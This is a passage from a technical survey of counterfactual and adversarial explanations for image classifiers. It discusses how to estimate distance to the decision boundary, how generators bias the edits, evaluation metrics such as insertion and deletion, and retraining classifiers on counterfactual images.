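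*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) compares how often different methods change the decision when the edit must stay within a given distance of the original. On pictures of skin lesions, the paper's own method succeeded in 67% of cases within a limit of 0.48 on LPIPS, a distance based on the internal responses of a neural network. A GAN and a diffusion model succeeded more often only when larger changes were allowed. The GAN also turned very different originals into nearly identical images, so it almost certainly did not find the closest image to each one. These results show that closer edits were possible, but not how close the best method came to the smallest possible change.

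According to *LeapFactual* (2025), latent-space searches by optimisation typically stop soon after they cross the classifier's boundary. This should keep the excess small, but the paper regards it as a weakness because the resulting image may not yet have the real features of the new class. The classifier's boundary can differ from the one between the classes in the data, which the paper calls the true boundary. For explaining how the classifier decides, the relevant distance is to its own boundary, even if that boundary is in the wrong place.

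*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the classifier as linear near the image. The estimate takes little computation and is exact for a linear classifier. For a neural network, it can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance. It measures distance between the network's internal representations of images rather than between their pixels.

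Two simple tests can give a lower bound on how much larger a finished edit is than necessary. The first blends the edited image with the original to find the smallest share of the edit that still changes the decision. If 40% is enough, an edit of size 6 shrinks to 2.4, although the blended image may look less natural. The second runs an ordinary attack on the original image. If the attack finds a perturbation of size 2.2, the true minimum is at most 2.2, so the edit is at least 3.8 larger than necessary. The edit's size is then a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary, but the edit may still be a good explanation, because the attack's perturbation may be invisible noise.

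### Getting a better estimate

The most effective improvement is to run several different attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments with thorough settings, the best combination of three attacks came within 4.7% of the minimum on MNIST and 2.5% on CIFAR-10. Adding the other four attacks reduced these gaps only to 4.1% and 2.2%.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of passes among the attacks. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever one raises the optimality score most per extra pass. Some attacks need only 100 or 200 passes, because running them longer rarely finds anything better. They compared the resulting combinations with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 classifiers not used to choose the combinations. With 4,000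 passes and the L2 norm, their combination did at least as well on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. For the L1 norm, it did at least as well on eight classifiers with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. The measure still relies on the best result of the available attacks, so it can't reveal an error they all share.

Restarts are worth adding if there are enough passes for them. APGD in the ART library scored low because it had too few. The digit experiments also show that random starts may not help where the gradient leads the wrong way. Starting one attack from another attack's result may be more useful, since a small move in the right direction was enough for Carlini and colleagues to reach the minimum.

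Explanations also let us check an attack's results for consistency without running more attacks. Any perturbation confined to a set of pixels is still available when the set grows, so the true distance for the larger set can't be greater. As an explanation adds pixels to the relevant set, Robustness-S_r must never rise, and the robustness of the complement must never fall. If the results break this rule, the attack has missed a smaller perturbation. Reusing the perturbations found for smaller sets corrects the error, again without more attacks.

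Running many attacks for each of Greedy-AS's 45,000 distance estimates would take a lot of computation. Choosing the pixels with one fast attack, then measuring only the nine final relevant sets and their complements with a strong combination of attacks, would take much less. It would also make an explanation less likely to score well because the fast attack failed, since the final measurement wouldn't depend on that attack alone.

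Only a lower bound on the distance can show how much error remains. Fel and colleagues note that binary search can estimate the distance with a verifier as well as with an attack. If the verifier proves that no perturbation up to 0.9 changes the decision and an attack succeeds at 1.25, the true distance lies between those values. If another set's distance lies between 1.3 and 1.6, the order of the two sets is certain, but it would be uncertain if the ranges overlapped.

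When only one of the bounds can be reported, the safer choice is the one that can't make the explanation look better than it is. For Robustness-S_r, that is an attack's upper bound. For the robustness of the complement, it is a verified lower bound, because an attack that fails to find the smallest change overstates the robustness, which counts in the explanation's favor. A loose lower bound could still make a good explanation look poor. Hsieh and colleagues used attacks for both criteria because verification was too slow and often gave much looser bounds.

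Where verifying every image would take too much computation, exact distances for a sample can provide a statistical lower bound. Marro and Lombardi used such a sample to fit a limit below which the true distance should fall only 1% of the time. With the thorough attack settings, the true distance fell below this limit for 0.9 to 1.2% of the images left out of the fitting, depending on the network. The method requires a network small enough for an exact solver. They tested it only with perturbations of the whole image, so anyone using it for explanations would have to refit the limit with perturbations confined to sets of pixels.

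## Does the altered image reveal the classifier or the generator?

The smallest change a search finds can still mislead, because a generative model may have determined which changes the search could consider. Hsieh and colleagues object to this bias, whereas Chang and colleagues distrust changes made without a generative model because the resulting images look unnatural.

If the classifier assigns an altered image to another class, the alteration was enough to change its decision, however the image was made. The generative model affects which alterations the search can find and which unneeded changes come with them. An altered image can therefore show that the classifier responds to a feature, provided someone has isolated that feature from the rest of the alteration. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores the features that did not change.

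### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Both are found by searching for the closest input that the model puts in another class. Yet a rejected loan applicant learns something from hearing that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough, while an image with invisible noise seems to explain nothing. Wachter and colleagues argued that this is because researchers who study attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many variables, and because the resulting images don't belong to any "possible world".

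Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Changing fewer variables isn't enough to make an explanation, because attacks that alter a single pixel succeed on most images and that pixel still explains nothing. Adversarial images are also possible in the real world, since they can still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the print with a poor camera. They think the difference lies in what the variables mean, since income means something to the applicant and the redness of one pixel doesn't. They conclude that explaining a neural network requires finding meaning in its hidden layers, such as a neuron that responds to hubcaps.

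Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that an adversarial example must by definition be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always right would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because the closest image to a "3" that it calls a "9" would really be a 9. Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough to work.

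This also explains why searches over pixels usually end in adversarial examples. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and images of different classes lie far apart. The closest array that the classifier labels differently is therefore probably one that its training did not prepare it for. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which common methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their results can be.

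Under Freiesleben's distinction, whether an altered image is adversarial depends on its true label, which usually comes from people, and not just on how the classifier behaves. A method that keeps only the changes people recognise therefore selects by a human standard, which the classifier may not use.

### Whether invisible noise belongs in the explanation

Defenders of direct attacks argue that sensitivity to invisible noise is a fact about the classifier, so a method that filters the noise out, as ACE does, explains the classifier less faithfully. Defenders of generators reply that such noise never occurs in ordinary use. This is a reasonable assumption for a hospital's own scans, but not for a system that receives images from people who want to fool it.

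The reply also requires the classifier's response to noise to be separate from how it handles ordinary images. Freiesleben describes a 2019 proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data that do predict the class but that people don't use. If so, the classifier relies on these patterns for ordinary photographs too, and a generator that suppresses them hides part of how the classifier normally works. On rival accounts, adversarial examples lie in improbable regions of the data or slightly outside it, near a tilted decision boundary. Anyone interested only in ordinary images would then lose little by leaving them out. The disagreement about explanations is therefore partly about why adversarial examples exist.

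Generators don't exclude all such changes either. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, trained a second network to imitate a classifier and checked whether edits that changed the classifier's decision also changed the second network's. The classifier detected smiles in pictures of faces, and its training pictures contained a copyright tag planted as a shortcut. The second network changed its decision for only 12.4% of DiME's successful edits, 14.8% of FastDiME's and 55.9% of ACE's. The remaining edits probably exploited peculiarities of the original classifier, even though all three methods use a diffusion model.

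### What a generative model adds and leaves out

Generative models learn which features occur together, so they tend to change them together. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* when explaining a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Their method edits an image along one direction of a learned dictionary at a time. Edits along a direction labelled "tracks" changed the classifier's decision, but they often changed the whole scene instead of adding rails. Many of the edited images showed a view down an empty track, which the classifier classified as a freight car. This error is a real fault in the classifier, but the edits change so much that we can't tell whether the rails, the viewpoint or the missing train caused it.

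Freiesleben gives a simpler case, in which a bank would accept either of two altered versions of a loan application, and the second differs from the first only in also changing the applicant's gender. An applicant who saw only the second version would think that gender had mattered, although it had no effect. To find such irrelevant changes in an edited image, one can restore the changed parts one at a time and run the classifier again after each.

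Rare features have the opposite problem: a generator may leave them out, as C-VCE almost always did with beards on women.

An infilling model can also restore the hidden object, as LaMa did with the rose hips. Suppose the classifier's probability for "dog" is 0.9 with the dog in view and 0.1 without it. If the infilling model draws another dog in 70% of its samples, the average probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The region's importance then appears to be 0.24 instead of 0.8. The lower value is correct by Chang and colleagues' definition, because the surroundings suggest a dog. But it reflects how predictable the region is at least as much as how the classifier uses it.

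This ability to recover the object can also be an advantage. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images and judged each infilling method by how well it recovered the probability of the correct class. The VAE and the GAN did best. Recovering the object is desirable when pixels are removed at random, but not when the mask covers the object on purpose.

### A watermark the generator cannot draw

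Suppose a classifier gives the class "Granny Smith" the score

s = 4a + 6w − 3,

where a measures, from 0 to 1, how much the fruit looks like a green apple, and w measures how visible a watermark is. The decision is "Granny Smith" when the score is positive. The generator learned from pictures without watermarks, so w is zero in everything it draws.

A reddish apple with no watermark has a = 0.25 and w = 0, which gives a score of −2. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary raises a by 0.15 and w by 0.23, so it mostly adds a faint watermark. The generator can't draw a faint watermark, so the search instead raises a to 0.75, which produces a realistic picture of a greener apple on the boundary. Making the apple slightly greener still changes the decision. However long the search runs, a viewer would conclude from the result that the classifier bases its decision on the fruit,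 although a full watermark adds 6 to the score and the greenest possible apple adds only 4.

If the same reddish apple has a clear watermark, its score is 1 + 6 − 3 = 4, so the classifier calls it a Granny Smith. A method that adds noise to the whole picture and then removes it may lose the watermark, because the generator can't redraw it. The score then falls to −2 before the search has made any deliberate change. If the search also makes the apple a little redder, the viewer may attribute the new decision to the colour. A simple check is to let the generator rebuild the image without guidance and classify the result. If the decision has already changed, the cause is something the generator lost or altered.

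Infilling does better on this second picture. Replacing the watermark with plain background lowers the score from 4 to −2, while replacing the apple lowers it only to 3. So a generator that can't draw a shortcut may still expose it by erasing it, but only in images that contain the shortcut.

A generator that can draw the watermark may reveal it directly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows an image edited from "not smiling" to "smiling" in which the mouth stays the same and the watermark becomes more opaque. If the generator is trained on the classifier's own data, its training images are more likely to contain the shortcut. But the generator may then also learn to draw the shortcut whenever it draws the class, which brings back the problem of features that change together.

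### Help from a second classifier

Some methods add another model besides the generator. DVCE uses an auxiliary robust classifier to steer its edits away from noise. In *Back to the Feature*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) object that the edits then depend on both classifiers and may no longer reflect how the target classifier decides. DVCE limits the auxiliary classifier's influence on each step, but over many steps that influence can strongly affect which features appear.

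The objection is sound, but the images still have some value. If the target classifier changes its decision on the finished image, the visible change was enough to alter that decision, although the auxiliary classifier may have favoured it over another change that matters more to the target classifier. Wang and colleagues extend the objection to a later method that names the target class in a text prompt, because the generator then also draws on what it learned about that class.

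They propose a method for videos, BTTF, that takes guidance only from the target classifier. It gives an image-to-video diffusion model the first frame of the original video and adjusts the random noise from which the model generates the rest:

1. Adjust the noise until the model roughly reproduces the original video.
2. Adjust it further until the classifier chooses the target class, with a penalty for changing the visual style.

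BTTF uses the same text prompt for every class. Wang and colleagues tested it on an emotion classifier that misclassified every video under attack. BTTF changed the classifier's decision in 99% of cases, and the examples show recognisable changes in facial expression. PGD succeeded in 100% of cases, but by adding noise. At least for this classifier, meaningful edits did not require help from a robust classifier. On synthetic videos of moving shapes, BTTF had a flip rate of 97% and an FID of 27.5, while the best of three versions of ordinary classifier guidance had a flip rate of 100% and an FID of 68.0. BTTF takes about two hours to process a four-second video.

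BTTF also exposed a fault in an action classifier. When Wang and colleagues asked for "kicking", the edited videos showed a person stepping backwards but no kick. In many training videos for that class, one person kicked while another stepped back to avoid it. This classifier had undergone adversarial training, so the case doesn't show that BTTF can find similar faults in classifiers without such training.

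BTTF removes the auxiliary classifier but keeps the generator, which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on the classifier's training videos in two of their three experiments. That fine-tuning may have made a backward step easy for the generator to produce. Even so, the altered video reveals something about the classifier, because it classified a video without a kick as "kicking".

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, go further and remove the separate image encoder. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the features that the classifier itself computes just before its decision. In this feature space, the boundary between two classes is flat, and Mirror-CFE reflects an image's features across it. Halfway to the reflection, the classifier assigns the two classes equal probability, and beyond that point it assigns the target class the higher probability.

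The classifier alone determines this path, but a trained network must still turn the features into pixels. When Chowdhury and colleagues penalised differences from the original image, that network learned to reproduce the original and add invisible noise that changed the decision. They replaced the penalty with one that makes distances between images roughly follow distances between features. Using the classifier's own features reduces the influence of other models, but the image still depends on the training of the network that draws it.

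At the other extreme, *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier. The method takes two sets of images, such as images of healthy people and of patients, separates what the sets share from what is specific to each, and swaps only the specific factors. He and Gori consider it an advantage that the results are less sensitive to a classifier's biases and shortcuts. That makes sense for studying a disease, but the method would produce the same images whichever classifier a hospital used, so the images can't explain how any particular classifier decides.

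### Grading an explanation with the generator that made it

A generator can also influence the score an explanation receives. In one test, Chang and colleagues graded FIDO's maps with the same GAN that had helped make them. These maps favour pixels that the GAN can't restore from their surroundings, so removing those pixels lowers the class score quickly if the GAN also does the filling during the test.

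Their partial answer is that maps made by filling in pixels with a VAE or local averages, instead of the GAN, also scored well. But these methods also predict missing pixels from their surroundings, so they may favour many of the same pixels as the GAN.

The GAN version also scored best on the saliency metric, which is more independent evidence because that metric involves no infilling. A fuller test would evaluate every map with every infilling method, including one that wasn't used to make any of the maps. If the GAN's map scored best only when the GAN was also used to evaluate it, its advantage would come from using the same infilling method for both.

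### Experiments that separate the two influences

The most direct way to separate the classifier's influence from the generator's is to change one and keep the other. Chang and colleagues changed each in turn. They first compared infilling methods with the same classifier and search, and the large differences in the saliency metric show that the infilling method affects the map. They then kept the GAN and explained three networks, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. For one picture of a bird, AlexNet's map emphasised the body, while the other two emphasised the head. This suggests that the classifier affects the map as well, although the comparison covered only a few pictures and nobody knew which maps were correct.

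Planting a shortcut in the training data lets researchers check explanations against a known answer. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues generated pictures of a square on a plain background and trained a classifier to judge the square's brightness. In the training pictures, the background's brightness was correlated with the square's, and the classifier learned to rely mainly on the background. They then compared four explanation methods that used the same type of diffusion model, including their own method, SCE, which follows the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier. They also tested SCE with parts removed.

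The background score in the table compares how often the edits changed the background with how often the background really dominated. A score near 100 is best. The last column gives the share of successful edits that also changed the decision of a second network trained to imitate the classifier.

| Method | Flip rate | Background score | Second network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7 | 100% |
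| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0 | 28.4% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4 | 36.7% |
| SCE | 100% | 103.9 | 96.1% |
| SCE without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 55.1 | 41.4% |
| SCE without the smoothed imitation | 2.0% | 0.0 | 50.0% |

DiME and FastDiME mostly missed the feature that the classifier relied on, and ACE rarely changed the decision. Their searches seem to have got stuck. The diffusion model was probably not the cause, because SCE changed the background with the same type of model. Removing the diffusion model from SCE roughly halved both the flip rate and the background score, so in this experiment the generator helped to reveal what the classifier relied on. However, these pictures vary in only four ways, all of which a diffusion model can easily learn.

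SCE also depends on an auxiliary network, though this one is trained to imitate the target, and SCE almost always failed without it. The agreement column may favour SCE because it measures whether an edit works on another imitation of the same classifier. Bender and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such scores can't distinguish a meaningful edit from an adversarial pattern that works on several networks. They suggest that some of SCE's high scores on faces came from masks and textures of this kind.

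In that paper, the researchers also planted a shortcut in real photographs by filtering the training pictures so that a jet of water helped to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. Their method then ranked the directions in its dictionary by how many edits changed the real classifier's decision and moved the intended feature. The water jet came first, with 92 such edits. Before the generator drew the images, the method had predicted 444 changes for the water jet and 309 for a direction labelled "hertfordshire", but only 4 of those 309 held up. Testing the drawn image on the real classifier therefore matters. But the researchers had used the dictionary's own water-jet direction to filter the pictures, so they knew in advance that the method could represent this shortcut.

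Another approach is to give several classifiers the same edited images. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* describes a test with classifiers trained on three data sets, in which a planted shortcut correlates with the class to different degrees. A separate classifier guides edits that add or remove the shortcut, and the researchers measure how much each tested classifier's confidence changes. Because the images are the same, any difference in response must come from the classifiers. However, someone has to suspect the shortcut beforehand.

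*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) edits images to change one classifier's prediction, then runs other classifiers on the edited images. If another classifier's prediction also changes, the paper infers that the two classifiers share features. The method detected correlations that the researchers had planted. However, this inference could be wrong if the generator changes correlated features together. For example, if the generator adds make-up whenever it adds a smile, a make-up classifier will respond to the edited images even if the smile classifier ignores make-up.

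None of these experiments pairs a classifier that uses a known shortcut with a generator trained on pictures without that shortcut. A decisive test would train two classifiers, one that relies on a watermark and one that ignores it, and two generators, one trained on pictures with watermarks and one on pictures without, and then run the same search on all four combinations. For the apple example, the table shows the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary in each combination, assuming that the classifier that ignores the watermark has the score 4a − 3. The starting picture is the reddish apple without a watermark.

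| | Generator can draw watermarks | Generator cannot draw watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on watermarks | apple +0.15, watermark +0.23 | apple +0.50 |
| Classifier ignores watermarks | apple +0.50 | apple +0.50 |

The generator that can't draw watermarks produces the same explanation for two classifiers that work differently. Results from real networks would be less clear, so the researchers would need to train each model several times to learn how much the edits vary by chance. They would also need to add real watermarks to unedited photographs to confirm which classifier relies on them. For DVCE, they could keep the target classifier and the generator fixed and swap the auxiliary classifier to measure how much the edits depend on it.

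## Do better scores on these criteria mean better explanations?

Unless researchers have planted a shortcut for a photograph classifier to learn, they don't know the right explanation for its decision, so they compare methods by their scores instead. A better score is weak evidence of a better explanation if the method was designed to optimize that score. Fel and colleagues pointed out that Greedy-AS's lead on the robustness criteria has this weakness, because PGD is used both to produce its explanations and to score them.

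Hsieh and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and also scored Greedy-AS on insertion and deletion, which involve no attack. It came first on three of four tests. When Fel and colleagues ran the same tests, Greedy-AS still led on Robustness-S_r but came last on three of the four.

| Test | Greedy-AS (Hsieh and colleagues) | Best rival there | Greedy-AS (Fel and colleagues) | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
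| MNIST, insertion (higher is better) | 270.75, first of 9 | 228.64 | 0.497, last of 9 | 0.736 |
| MNIST, deletion (lower is better) | 94.24, first of 9 | 113.21 | 0.260, last of 9 | 0.089 |
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 183.66, first of 9 | 150.81 | 0.047, last of 11 | 0.289 |
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 219.52, second of 9 | 143.27 | 0.088, ninth of 11 | 0.070 |

On CIFAR-10, which only Fel and colleagues tested, Greedy-AS came sixth of 11 on insertion.

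### Why the two teams disagree

The teams' settings differed in several ways.

| | Hsieh and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | convolutional, 99% accurate | five fully connected layers, over 98% accurate |
| ImageNet network | ResNet | VGG16 |
| Replacement value | random, between 0 and 1 | random, between 0 and 1 |
| Pixels inserted or deleted | top 5% to 45% | the whole image |
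| Quantity recorded | probably the raw class score | the class probability |
| Criterion that Greedy-AS optimised | not stated for these tests | Robustness-S_r |

The replacement value is unlikely to be the cause. Both teams used random values, and when Hsieh and colleagues also tried five fixed values, Greedy-AS never ranked below fourth on insertion.

The choice of criterion probably explains much of the conflict over insertion. Hsieh and colleagues link minimising Robustness-S_r to deletion and maximising the robustness of the complement to insertion, so they may have run Greedy-AS to maximise the latter for their insertion test. Fel and colleagues minimised Robustness-S_r. Changing a pixel may easily alter a decision even if that pixel does little to produce it. The classifier in the earlier example requires two bright pixels, so darkening either one removes the label "dog", but showing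 only one doesn't bring it back.

This can't explain the conflict over deletion. The version that Fel and colleagues used should do well on that test, yet it had the worst deletion score on MNIST. This contradicts Hsieh and colleagues' expectation that a good Robustness-S_r would mean a good deletion score, at least for this network.

The results may depend on whether the test records probabilities or raw class scores. Hsieh and colleagues' curves cover 40 percentage points, so the area under a curve of probabilities could be at most 40. Their areas run into the hundreds, which suggests that they plotted raw class scores. If removing some pixels lowers the score for "dog" from 8 to 5 and the score for "cat" from 3 to 0, the probability of "dog" stays at 0.993, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The same explanation can therefore do well on one version of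 the test and badly on the other.

The networks and the grouping of pixels could also contribute. EVA scored the cells of a 12 × 12 grid, but Fel and colleagues don't say whether Greedy-AS used the same cells. Hsieh and colleagues produced a leave-one-out map of a photograph in 0.85 seconds. That is far too little time to test some 50,000 pixels separately, so they must have grouped pixels for that method, and perhaps for Greedy-AS too. Running both versions of Greedy-AS on the same networks, with the same pixel groups and both kinds of score, would settle most of these questions.

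### Scores that depend on the texture of the map

Insertion and deletion also disagree within a single experiment. In Fel and colleagues' ImageNet results, the rankings of the 11 methods by the two scores have a correlation of about −0.3, so a method that does well on one tends to do slightly worse on the other.

Coarse maps tend to score better on insertion, and fine-grained maps tend to score better on deletion. The five methods that mark broad regions, including EVA and occlusion, have insertion scores from 0.232 to 0.289. The five based on pixel-level gradients have insertion scores from 0.050 to 0.201, but four of them have the best deletion scores. Hsieh and colleagues' results show a similar contrast. Fong and Vedaldi's smooth mask scored 135.98 on insertion, far better than a random ranking's 31.73, but 615.13 on deletion, far worse than the random ranking's 314.82.

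A likely reason is that a connected block of pixels shows a recognisable piece of the object, while scattered pixels show almost nothing. In the deletion test, replacing scattered pixels damages every part of the picture at once. Each score therefore favours a particular arrangement of pixels as well as a correct choice of pixels.

If we leave out Greedy-AS and rank the remaining methods in Fel and colleagues' comparison by Robustness-S_r and by insertion, the two rankings are similar on MNIST (a correlation of 0.90) but almost unrelated on the photographs in CIFAR-10 (−0.1) and ImageNet (0.1). Greedy-AS, the only method that ran attacks to improve its Robustness-S_r, had the best Robustness-S_r on MNIST and the worst insertion score. We would expect this if optimising the score had weakened its link to whatever else it normally indicates, although the MNIST correlation comes from only eight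 methods on one network, which is not much evidence.

EVA's lead also depends on the dataset and the metric. On MNIST, it ranked first on insertion, deletion and fidelity. On ImageNet, where it ran without its guarantee, it ranked first on insertion but fifth on deletion. The paper's text ranks it second on fidelity for ImageNet, but the scores in the paper put it third, behind RISE and Grad-CAM++.

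Researchers can also be tempted to trust a score only when their own method does well on it. SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution across many groups of features, beat Greedy-AS on deletion for ImageNet. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's result comes from adversarial artifacts, which are known to improve deletion scores. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to their own method, Greedy-AS, which selects pixels by their vulnerability to attack.

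### Sanity checks and stability

Two tests mentioned earlier look for properties that any good explanation should have. The sanity check, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, tests whether the explanation changes with the classifier. The sensitivity test checks whether the explanation stays stable when the image changes slightly. Hsieh and colleagues measured this by how many of the top 20% of pixels drop out of that set in the worst case. Their printed formula takes the largest overlap between the old and new sets, but the accompanying text makes clear that they mean the smallest. Taking the largest would make every method perfectly stable, because the unchanged image is among those compared.

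| Method | Correlation after randomising the last layer (lower is better) | Sensitivity on MNIST (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Nearest counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Expected gradients | not tested | 0.20 |
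| Random ranking | not tested | 0.85 |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many reference images, which makes it more stable. Greedy-AS's score of 0.61 means that a slight change to the image could replace 61% of the pixels it selected. Two random selections of a fifth of the pixels would differ in 80% of their pixels on average, so Greedy-AS is closer to chance than to perfect stability.

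Each test alone is easy to pass. A constant map would be perfectly stable, and random rankings would have a correlation near zero on the sanity check. Passing both is harder but still doesn't show that the map is right. Fong and Vedaldi's mask did better than Greedy-AS on both tests, yet its Robustness-S_r on ImageNet was 158.01, nearly three times the 56.11 of a random ranking.

### Agreement with people

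Hsieh and colleagues' user study used text, so it offers only indirect evidence about images. They trained a network that sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 71% accuracy. Thirty people with a background in computer science then received sentences with their correct topics and marked the five to seven most relevant words in each. Ten people marked each of the 30 sentences, and the researchers treated the most frequently marked words as the right answer.

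They then measured how well each method's top five words matched that answer. Greedy-AS scored 0.76 on mean average precision, which is higher when the right words are nearer the top of the list. Expected gradients scored 0.73, the plain gradient 0.71 and a random ranking 0.25. Of Greedy-AS's top five words, 68% were right, compared with 63% for expected gradients, a difference of a quarter of a word per sentence. A method called Anchor did best on the first word alone, which was right 93% of the time, compared with 83% for Greedy-AS.

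The participants never saw an explanation or the network's decision. They marked the words they considered relevant to the correct topic, so the study measures agreement with human expectations. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the result supports their method only if people can tell which words caused the network's prediction. If the network relied on an irrelevant word, an accurate explanation would include that word and score lower as a result. Fel and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias, since an explanation that makes sense to a person may still misdescribe the model.

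In the earlier studies by Boreiko, Augustin and their colleagues, people judged whether counterfactual images looked realistic, subtle or meaningful. A more direct test would show some participants explanations and others only the classifier's decisions, then ask both groups to predict its decisions on new images. If the first group did no better, the explanations would not have helped them understand the classifier, even if those explanations scored well on these criteria.

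### Whether the smallest change is the right aim

None of these scores determines what an explanation should achieve. In 2025, Bender and colleagues argued against searching for the closest realistic image that changes the decision, as counterfactual methods do. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a mixture of faint, unrelated changes is enough to alter the decision. A clear change to the mouth alone would be larger, but it would explain the decision better.

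They add that a classifier's score can have small irregularities even among realistic images, so a search for the smallest change that alters the decision may find one of these instead of a feature that matters more generally. They also consider a poor picture more valuable than a beautiful one if only the poor one shows which cue the classifier actually uses.

Their alternative adapts three requirements that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explanations of expert systems:

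- Fidelity requires the classifier to respond strongly to the edit, and not only because of a peculiarity of its own weights. The scores are the two used earlier for the pictures of squares: whether a second network agrees and whether the edit changes the dominant feature.
- Understandability requires the edit to change few meaningful features. The sparsity score is 1 minus the average change in the other features divided by the largest change. If four features change by 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the score is 1 − 0.067/0.8 = 0.92.
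- Sufficiency requires several different explanations of the same decision. The diversity score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two edits, so it is 0 if both change the same features in the same proportions and 1 if they change entirely separate ones.

SCE undoes unneeded changes at every step, whereas ACE does so only at the end. After finding one counterfactual image, SCE blocks the features it has just changed and searches for another. For a classifier of blond hair, some edits changed hair colour and others changed features associated with men or women, which suggests the classifier also used gender.

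SCE's diversity scores on two tasks with faces were 72.9% and 75.5%, compared with at most 51.9% for ACE, DiME and FastDiME. But it changed the classifier's "smile" decision in only 81% of cases, while the others changed it in at least 99%. The remaining scores count only successful edits, so they leave out the 19% of cases where SCE failed.

The argument against the smallest change is convincing if the goal is to learn which features a classifier generally relies on. It doesn't apply when Robustness-S is used to measure how easily a particular decision can be overturned, because the search should then find small irregularities near the image.

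### Using explanations to repair a classifier

Bender and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful. They started with classifiers that had learned a shortcut and applied a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

1. Generate counterfactual images for the biased classifier.
2. Ask a teacher to label each one. In practice the teacher would be an expert, but here a program with access to the right answers played the part.
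3. If the teacher says that the image still belongs to its original class, the edit has changed the classifier's decision without changing what matters. Add it to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and test it on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

The gain is the share of the original errors that disappears. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the gain is 50%. The table covers faces with a planted copyright tag and microscope images of breast tissue from two hospitals, in which the hospital was correlated with cancer.

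| Method | Faces, flip rate | Faces, second network agrees | Faces, gain | Tissue, flip rate | Tissue, second network agrees | Tissue, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

The flip rate, one of the most common scores, doesn't reliably predict how useful an explanation is. DiME changed the most decisions on the tissue images, but retraining on its edits made the classifier worse. Agreement with a second network better predicts the gain from retraining. It ranks the four methods correctly on the faces and misplaces only DiME on the tissue images. This makes sense, because retraining on edits that exploit one network's peculiarities does little to correct its use of the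 shortcut. But agreement isn't enough if few edits succeed. On the pictures of squares, ACE rarely changed the decision, and although the second network agreed with every successful edit, the gain was zero.

The test also shows that a large drop in the score for one requirement can matter little. Without the mechanism for diversity, SCE's diversity score on the squares fell from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%. These pictures contain only one shortcut, so a second explanation could add little.

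Bender and colleagues describe the procedure as a reproducible simulation of a human study. It simulates only part of such a study, because the teacher labels images but doesn't have to work out what the classifier relied on. An edit that no person could interpret might still be good training data. The gain is therefore a useful measure of how well the edits expose the classifier's errors, but it doesn't measure how well anyone understands the explanation.

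### Counterfactual images against other repairs

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods on nine versions of five data sets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Eight versions each had only 800 training images, of which only eight showed the rarest combination of class and shortcut. The ninth contained microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size is naturally correlated with its stage of growth but doesn't define it.

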